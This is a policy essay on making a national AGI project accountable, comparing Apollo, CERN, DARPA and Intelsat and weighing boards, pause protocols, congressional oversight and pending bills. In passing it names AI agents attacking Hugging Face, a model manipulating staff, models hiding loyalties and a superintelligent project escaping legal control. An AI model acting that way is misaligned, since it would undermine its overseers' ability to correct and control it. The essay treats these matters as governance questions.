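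With several private labs, more people might find out, depending on where the model runs. If the government used the model through a lab's own computers, employees who watch for misuse might see the requests. If it ran a copy on a classified network, the lab might know no more than the public. Lab employees can also resign and speak out more freely than people with security clearances. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

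The project's director and operators could refuse improper orders, and such refusals have mattered before. In 1972 Nixon's White House counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and he locked the list in his safe. FBI agents, by contrast, spied on and harassed civil rights and antiwar groups from 1956 to 1971, and the public learned of this only after burglars stole files from an FBI office. Nixon needed tax inspectors to carry out his audits, but a president with a compliant AGI could replace a reluctant director and might need only one willing operator.

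A private lab could refuse too, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. One company's refusal might not stop the surveillance, because the government could turn to another lab. But the refusal could alert people. The press and Congress knew about the Anthropic dispute within days.

The order would be hardest to stop in the centralized project. The organizers could sue, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who could not show that the government was about to intercept their calls. A lab fighting a government demand would not have that problem, because it would know what officials had asked for. Congress could cut the project's funds or impeach the president, but it would first have to learn about the order, and either step would take time. Criminal law might not deter the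 president much, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts. If other labs existed, the organizers could at least use those labs' models to secure their accounts and expose forged evidence.

A company head might give a similar order, perhaps against campaigners for stricter regulation. Some employees would probably learn of it, and they could go straight to the police or a newspaper. Prosecutors could get a warrant and seize the company's computers, as long as the company's AI had not become powerful enough to resist them.

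Prosecutors would also have to want to act, and government ownership could make them less willing. Trump has named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might take stakes in, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' stock is unconstitutional and would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry, much as Trump's own policies do. The labs could also gain influence over the government, because an administration that relied on a lab for dividends and for its military's best software would have good reasons not to investigate it.

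## Would Apollo, CERN or DARPA be a better model?

People who want a large public AI program without the Manhattan Project's secrecy usually suggest the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon; CERN, Europe's shared particle physics laboratory; or DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Researchers at Forethought have also suggested Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. To serve as a model for a national AGI project, any of these would have to work at the scale of a frontier lab, protect model weights and answer to somebody outside the executive branch.

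### Apollo

Congress created NASA, the agency that ran Apollo, through the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*. The president had to choose its administrator from civilian life and get the Senate's consent. The administrator worked under the president's direction, as Groves's superiors had. But NASA had to publicize its work as widely as practicable and let the public inspect its records, except for material that was classified or protected by another law. Nothing in the Act allowed it to withhold information from the congressional committees that supervised it. Congress also voted publicly on Apollo's funding every year, and in 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned landings as its budget shrank.

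Apollo included military officers even though it was under civilian control. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, directed the program from day to day, but he worked for an agency that had to answer Congress's questions.

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fast. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the rising pressure held it shut. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, although NASA had paid for research on this kind of fire. Secrecy had kept workers at Oak Ridge from knowing about a danger, but hundreds of trained people at NASA could have known about this one and still missed it, so openness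 does not guarantee safety.

Openness did make a real investigation possible. NASA investigated itself first, through a board whose eight members included six NASA employees. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft, many reporters predicted that the full story would never come out. The senators nevertheless judged the board's work thorough and noted that it criticized NASA's management. They also questioned officials and the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation. Their early sessions were closed, but the committee later published many of them, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Senate did not need NASA's permission to investigate, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission to study the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

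Even so, the senators nearly missed a harsh review of North American's management that a team under Phillips had sent the company in December 1965. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review in February 1967, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. The committee eventually got it from an unofficial source. NASA testified that the problems in the review had not caused the fire, but the committee said it should have heard about them anyway. Mondale complained that NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information".

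After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress ordered NASA to appoint a safety advisory panel, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy worried that the management failures might never have been discovered without the fire. Congress had a legal right to information from NASA, but its members had to know what to ask for.

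The idea of an Apollo program for AI dates to at least 2024, when Government Technology's *America Needs Apollo Program for AI Race* described a worldwide scramble for computing power. Chessen and Martell (2025) made a fuller case in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a public, civilian program that would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for safety research, power plants, and technical approaches that companies neglect. They estimate that an Apollo-scale effort would cost $100 billion a year, which would match Apollo's spending only at its peak.

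Chessen and Martell argue that a secret military project would alarm the public and could provoke China into a militarized race. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields rather than to be a "wonder weapon", so they think the country that applies it best will gain most. This is a good argument for spreading AI through the economy, but it leaves open who should control the most capable models. Chessen and Martell do not name a director, and under their program the frontier labs could still decide what to train and release.

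Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, called the Genesis Mission "the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo ...", Scientific American reported. But Genesis has neither a statute nor a duty to report to Congress, which are the parts of Apollo that matter most for accountability.

NASA's legal structure would also suit AI less well than it suited spaceflight. The 1958 Act left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department and let the president decide which agency should run a disputed project. Engineers could usually tell a moon lander from a missile, even when the rockets were similar, but a single frontier model can help design vaccines and plan cyberattacks. Under the same rule, a president could call an AGI project military and move all of it to the Pentagon.

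### CERN

Twelve European governments founded CERN under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The convention limits CERN to pure science, bars work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state has one vote on the Council. Budgets need approval from two-thirds of the states voting. Starting a new program, or appointing or dismissing the director-general, needs approval from two-thirds of all members. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

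No single president could command CERN, and no single country could easily close it. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member state sends two delegates to the Council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and the Council tries to reach near-unanimity even when a simple majority would do. Members pay according to national income. Together they owe about 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) in 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote.

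The European Commission has launched what supporters hope will become a "CERN for AI", the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute to help researchers build AI tools for science. The pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, according to EUbusiness's *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. At the rate forecast for 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would together spend that much in a couple of hours. In June 2026 RAISE was still a pilot and was recruiting academics for its advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

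RAISE is also slow. *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, in Science|Business, warned that most RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, by which time some forecasters expect superintelligence. The Commission hopes to include RAISE in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Dataconomy.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European research group, proposes a more ambitious institution in *Building CERN for AI*. Member countries would ultimately control it, and two independent expert boards would check its work against its goals. The founders would be EU states and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada. Tiers of membership would restrict access to sensitive technology, whereas CERN has a duty to publish. The group's later statement, *The RAISE trilemma*, urges the EU to decide what role it wants in AI and adopt policies that support that choice.

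Others want a CERN only for safety research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested such a laboratory to the Senate in May 2023. The same month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" to make AI safe with the urgency of the wartime program. The article named CERN, Apollo and DARPA among its inspirations. Governments have since set up national AI safety institutes, but no joint laboratory close to CERN's scale.

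Safety research suits CERN's rules better than building AGI does, because publishing a method for detecting deception in a model helps everyone. The researchers would still need access to the most capable models, which belong to companies. CERN's convention lets members withhold information for security reasons, and a state with a frontier lab would probably insist on the same exception.

One objection to using CERN as a model for building AGI is its pace. CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, will run until the early 2040s, and the CERN Council plans to decide on a successor in 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*. The favored design is a ring about 90 kilometers around. Its first phase would cost an estimated €16 billion, and heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* calls financing the greatest remaining challenge.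 Some of this delay comes from the size of the tunnel, which can't be dug quickly, but 25 governments also need time to agree on how to pay for it.

CERN's members also have little to fight over, because a government loses nothing when its neighbor learns the mass of the Higgs boson. CERN did once produce something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, and it gave the software away in 1993. That was a great public service, but publishing the weights of an AGI would make them available to every rival and criminal. If the members of a joint AGI project kept the weights secret instead, each would worry that another might take them and leave.

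### DARPA

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was founded in 1958, the same year as NASA. Its purpose is to keep the American military technically superior, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). It has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and other agencies to do the research. Its program managers think up projects, set the milestones and oversee the work, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. They typically serve less than five years, and their identity badges show the dates they will leave.

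In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, and about 250 programs. Its budget was about $3 billion, an average of $12 million per program. Programs typically run for three to five years. According to *The DARPA Model*, managers follow up promising results and end or redirect programs that fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes one failure in 2011, when an experimental hypersonic aircraft lost much of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a 30-minute flight.

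DARPA can stop a program relatively easily because nobody's permanent job depends on it and the agency has no plant to keep running. Groves had spent too much on Oak Ridge and Hanford to stop work there as easily. But DARPA's small, temporary programs cannot produce a frontier model.

Outsiders have less control over DARPA than over NASA. Congress approves DARPA's budget and in the early 1970s restricted the agency to research with a direct military use. But the Congressional Research Service records a complaint that DARPA had acted without "appropriate consultation with Congress" or clear principles to protect privacy. In 2003 Congress ended most funding for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Some of the program's tools moved to the intelligence agencies, where the public could see even less of them.

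Britain has copied DARPA's method without the military connection. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an independent public body sponsored by the science ministry. By March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programs, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It has committed more than £500 million. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive since February, used to run an office at DARPA. ARIA presents its accounts to Parliament, but the law that created it exempts it from freedom of information requests.

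One of ARIA's programs, Safeguarded AI, shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. ARIA had planned a competition to fund a dedicated team that would develop the machine-learning abilities the program needed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had canceled the competition shortly before applications closed because its staff expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of those abilities soon. Few government agencies would have dropped a plan so quickly, but ARIA did so because private labs were moving faster than any team it could fund.

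### Intelsat

President John Kennedy's administration wanted a global satellite network to impress developing countries and beat the Soviet Union at something in space. It also wanted to head off AT&T, the telephone monopoly, which was planning a system that officials expected to serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries formed Intelsat to own the network, and COMSAT managed it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than people usually recognize, because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value.

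Intelsat weighted votes by expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60% at first. Major decisions needed a further 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. If they held out for 60 days, the extra votes needed for certain decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the United States could then proceed without European votes. In practice the members decided most things unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Americans had promised to renegotiate in return for quick agreement, and from 1973 new terms capped their votes at 40%.

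Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more labs to do the work. The United States would get 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

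The second of those conditions would be the main restraint on the United States. Only countries could vote, but companies could buy up to 23% of the shares. If companies bought that full 23%, the United States would hold more than two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself, and only the need for five other founders would restrain it.

The plan also provides physical safeguards. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of six founders. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Unless special hardware hid the weights from the operators, whoever controlled the American data centers could copy the decrypted weights,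 and the switches would then be useless.

Forethought does not claim in its 2025 report that an international project is desirable, and Hadshar, a co-author, had argued a few months earlier that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. The 2026 plan tentatively favors an international project but is presented as work in progress that its author does not intend to pursue. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main reason for an international project. The first AGI project might gain so much power that its board became a de facto world government, and several democracies could resist a would-be dictator better than one could.

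The Americans also had more to offer in 1964. They had a large lead in communications satellites, whereas private companies now own nearly all the AI chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan play roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill, so allies would have more bargaining power than they did over satellites.

### Scale, security and outside control

| Model | Could it build at frontier scale? | Could it protect model weights? | Does it answer to anyone outside the executive? |
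|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes, if Congress paid as much as it did at Apollo's peak | Probably, with help from security agencies | Yes, to Congress, which has a legal right to information |
| CERN | Not on its present budget | Not without dropping its duty to publish | Yes, to member governments collectively |
| DARPA | No, its bets are too small | Partly, though contractors would hold the weights | Mainly to Congress, through the budget |
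| Intelsat for AGI | Perhaps, if members and investors paid | Uncertain, with more countries to secure | Yes, to allied governments on major decisions |

Cost is the hardest problem for any of these models. According to Forethought's 2026 plan, a single training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. Even spending the same share of the economy as Apollo did at its peak would not cover that, and Congress has balked at far smaller sums for the Genesis Mission. A public project would therefore probably depend on the frontier labs and their investors, whatever model it followed.

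That dependence would weaken the government's control. Brooke and Percy suspected that North American Aviation had performed badly partly because it thought NASA couldn't replace it after signing the contract. NASA could at least send Phillips to inspect the factory, and his team knew enough about spacecraft to recognize poor work. An agency that hired the only lab capable of building AGI would have just as little choice of supplier, and its inspectors might have to rely on the lab's own models to check the work.

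Apollo offers the best model of accountability for a purely American project. The law that created NASA provided for a civilian head, public budgets and a committee that could demand answers, while still allowing classification. A similar agency could guard the model's weights and publish its safety tests. This arrangement would not protect against a president and a congressional majority who agreed to misuse the system, since they could change the law.

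Allied governments would be harder to persuade, which is the best argument for Intelsat, but they would protect their own interests first. Suppose a president used an already approved model to spy on American protesters. Canada or Japan might never see the requests, and if they did, they might prefer not to risk a quarrel with their most powerful ally. The protesters would still need Congress, a court or a newspaper to uncover the spying.

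## What rules could make a national AGI project answerable?

Even an agency with NASA's duty to inform Congress would need rules on who could stop a training run and who would check the project's safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven "safety features" for a centralized project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't say how many interviews she held or what each expert said, so her proposals rest mainly on her own arguments and on precedents from other dangerous industries.

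### The seven features

| Feature | What it involves | What it would need from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Safety reports, an emergency channel and a way to dissent | Stronger whistleblower laws |
| Pause protocols | Staff and leaders can halt training | Nothing for internal rules; a statute to bind the president |
| Board oversight | Experts approve or block major steps | A law creating the board and its powers |
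| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work; a separate team estimates the danger | A law, if the auditor is a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises | Money |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Money |
| Automated research plan | Limits how far AI can speed up the project's research | Nothing, if the board can enforce it |

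Hastings-Woodhouse calls for new legislation mainly for the board and whistleblowers. A president could order most of the other measures, but a later president could cancel them. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order also cannot create new funding or legal authority.

The board, made up of civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks, would have the most power. A supermajority would have to approve each new frontier model before training, after initial training, before internal use, and before it got access to more systems or data. At each step the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Reactor designers, for example, must show American regulators that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

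Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than those of 2025. A board that strictly required one would probably force the project to pause, perhaps for a long time. She accepts such a pause, but a president who had started the project to beat China might not.

The scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 had no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead model an AGI board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. The department must answer their recommendations but can reject them. She would make the AGI board's decisions binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on civilian reactors.

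Legal authority might not protect the board's members from being fired, as President Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Congress could make the board harder to bypass by forbidding the project to spend money on any training run the board had not approved. Congress could not give that veto to one of its own committees, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to override an executive decision.

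The limits on what the board could consider leave a larger gap. Hastings-Woodhouse would restrict it as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic decisions to other officials. If a president used a reliable, well-tested model to spy on protesters, the board might have no grounds to object. She considers the concentration of power outside her paper's scope, though she wants a crisis plan in case people inside the project attempt a coup.

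### Stopping work and speaking up

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the person who asked for the halt would have to justify it to the project's auditors and risk monitors. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

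Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power at an AGI project, but extending a halt would require approval from more senior staff. It seems more likely that worried employees would hesitate to use the power, since a junior researcher who halted the president's top priority might expect to be fired.

The dissent channel addresses that fear. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that must resolve each dispute, so that leaders cannot read a complaint and do nothing. At the NRC, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. In her version, dissenters could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case, and they could appeal.

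Current law protects federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who suspected that a model might learn to deceive its testers could struggle to show that the danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has yet tested whether the law covers people who use dissent channels, and she also wants Congress to specify that it does. Neither change would allow an employee to give classified information to a newspaper.

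Dissenters also need someone to report to. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that teams report to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model uses a certain multiple of its predecessor's computing power, and whenever it shows a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

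Auditors would check whether staff followed these rules. The Defense Department's inspector general can already obtain records and investigate whistleblowers' complaints, and GAO can audit the project's spending. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks both probably lack the necessary AI expertise, so she suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team's only job would be to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to proceed wouldn't also decide how dangerous proceeding was. Forecasters have no established method for this, however.

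### How Congress oversees secret programs today

The Pentagon would probably make a classified AGI project a special access program, which has stricter rules on who may know about it than other programs at the same classification level. Under a 1987 law, 10 U.S.C. 119, the secretary of defense must send the armed services and appropriations committees an annual report describing each such program and its cost. The Pentagon must also notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new program. A similar law covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

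The secretary can waive the usual report on a program if including the information would harm national security. Only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee then receive the information. At most, about a dozen members of Congress might know about a "waived" AGI project, compared with the seven who knew about the bomb in 1944.

Congress also has two intelligence committees, which it created in the 1970s after investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed", the same standard the AEC had to meet with the Joint Committee. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members: the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two committees.

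This system has failed in several ways. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

After the September 11 attacks, a few members of Congress learned that the National Security Agency was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the program because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The program continued, and *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. An AGI project would be even harder for a senator to evaluate without help.

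Secrecy can also keep bad news from the officials in charge. In April 1990 Cheney, then secretary of defense, told Congress that the Navy's secret A-12 attack plane was on schedule. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was late and over budget, and Cheney canceled the plane the following January.

Inspectors general depend partly on the officials they investigate. The secretary of defense can stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

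### Courts, allies, rivals and the AI itself

A court could check the project's power even if Congress never learned of an abuse. Since 1978 a special court of federal judges has heard the government's secret requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. Congress could likewise require a warrant before a national project used its model to search Americans' messages. A judge would then consider the rights of the protesters in the earlier example, even if they never found out about the surveillance.

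The existing court's record is mixed. It usually hears only the government's side, and it secretly allowed the National Security Agency to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, exposed this in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had not authorized it. Congress then told the court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases. A court for an AGI project would need such lawyers from the start, with enough technical help to question the government's claims.

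Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unsuitable director, but the president could still fire a confirmed director who refused an unlawful order. A requirement for allied consent would be harder for a president to remove. Forethought argues that the median leader in a group of democracies is less likely to want authoritarian rule than a leader picked at random. That is a reason to give allies a vote on major decisions, though they might not notice abuses inside the United States or care enough to object.

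Keeping several projects would preserve experts who could recognize misconduct. As a compromise, Congress could let one closely monitored project train the underlying model and require the project to let several companies adapt and sell that model. This would spread commercial power, but the project would still hold the most capable system.

Developers could also train the model to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Officials could undo this by retraining it, so Congress could require more than one institution to approve any change to the model's goals, and let outside experts test it for hidden loyalties. An official could still lie to the model, for example by describing campaign volunteers as a terrorist cell and asking it to monitor them, and the model might have no way to check.

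### Would it be better to regulate private labs?

As of December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft in June would have overridden some of them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

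- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July. It called for independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored it, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
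- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced this bill on December 3. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test it.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Two Democrats and a Republican released a discussion draft on December 2 but had not yet introduced the bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models became more capable.

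None of these bills has become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the administration prefers to work with AI companies without regulating them. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies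 allow (ARI, 2026). They asked for independent audits and mandatory standards, but Trahan's revised bill would not provide the standards.

One clear advantage of regulating private labs is that the regulator and the developer are separate. If the Commerce Department ordered a lab to stop, the lab could sue, but it would have to obey unless a court intervened. To stop a national project, the commerce secretary would have to overrule another member of the cabinet, and the president could fire either of them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

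Some of the bills' rules would also be weaker against the government. People harmed by a lab's model could sue under the SAFE AI Act, but the government would probably have the same legal protection that defeated lawsuits by families living downwind of the Nevada tests. Congress would have to waive that protection for the project. Schiff's earlier HALO Act is closer to what a national project would need because it regulates the government's own conduct. It would require a clear chain of command for the military's use of AI (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). It would also keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons and let personnel report misuse anonymously.

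### Would these checks have changed the bomb project?

| Check | Nearest equivalent in 1942–1945 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Binding expert board | The Interim Committee's scientific advisers | Safer plants; probably the same decision on Hiroshima |
| Right to halt work | None | Small, because most workers did not know the dangers |
| Dissent channel | Szilard's petition, which Groves held | Truman might have read it and probably rejected it |
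| Inspector general | Truman's Senate committee, which the War Department turned away | Might have stopped the plutonium injections |
| Notice to committees | Briefings for seven leaders in 1944 | Earlier knowledge, probably the same votes |
| Senate-confirmed director | The Army's choice of Groves | Probably none |
| Cleared court | None | None on the bombing, which no statute restricted |
| Allied consent | Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement | None; Britain agreed |
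| Several projects | Separate laboratories, all under Groves | Independent labs might have shared safety warnings sooner |
| Systems that refuse orders | Officers and aircrews who could have refused | None; they carried out the mission |

Most of these checks would probably not have prevented the attack on Hiroshima, because the people holding them would have approved it. The clearest evidence is that Britain had a legal veto and readily consented. Requiring public consent might not have made a difference either, since 85% of Americans approved of the bombing in an August 1945 Gallup poll.

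The checks would have helped more with safety. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded his colleagues that this was practically impossible. They handled the question well, but informally and among themselves. A safety board would have required a written safety case, and it could have required one from Hanford's managers before they released radioactive iodine over farms.

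An independent intelligence office could have forced a review of the project's purpose. In November 1944, an American mission that reported to Groves found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb, yet the project continued. A review might not have stopped it, because Roosevelt and Churchill had by then discussed using the bomb against Japan, but someone would have had to explain why the project should continue without the German threat that had started it.

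A rule requiring separate approval for each atomic bombing would have had the best chance of changing events. Truman imposed that rule on August 10, the day after Nagasaki, and no third attack followed. If it had applied from the start, someone would have had to ask him about the second bomb while Japan's leaders were still absorbing the news of the first. An AGI project could likewise separate approval to train a model from approval to use it, and require a new decision for each dangerous use.

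Checks may be able to do more than they did during the war, when the president, Congress and the public mostly wanted the same thing. More people would be willing to object to a president who ordered illegal surveillance, but they would have to know about it.

### Could the project ignore its rules?

One objection is that a project with decisive power might not have to obey any law. Once superintelligence had replaced most of the people whose cooperation a director needs, the board could order a halt but would have no way to enforce it.

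The best reply is that the project would not start with such power. It would first need many chips, a lot of electricity and the cooperation of the best researchers. While the project was securing these, rules could determine who held the weights, who set the model's goals and who saw its test results. A plotter would have to break those rules while other people could still intervene. If the rules held, the first system powerful enough to ignore the law would be less likely to obey only one person.

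The history of the bomb partly supports this reply. Civilian custody helped Truman keep the bombs from the military in 1948, but he and Eisenhower later relaxed that rule in response to new threats. Early rules for AGI could come under the same pressure once China seemed close to catching up. Physical safeguards, such as splitting the keys to the weights among several institutions, might last longer because a president could not remove them just by signing an order.

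The rules would also have to take effect in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its protections would start in mid-2028. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030, but in his recent letter to investors he moved the date up to 2028. Congress would have more influence over a national project if it wrote the rules into the first appropriation, while the director still needed the money.
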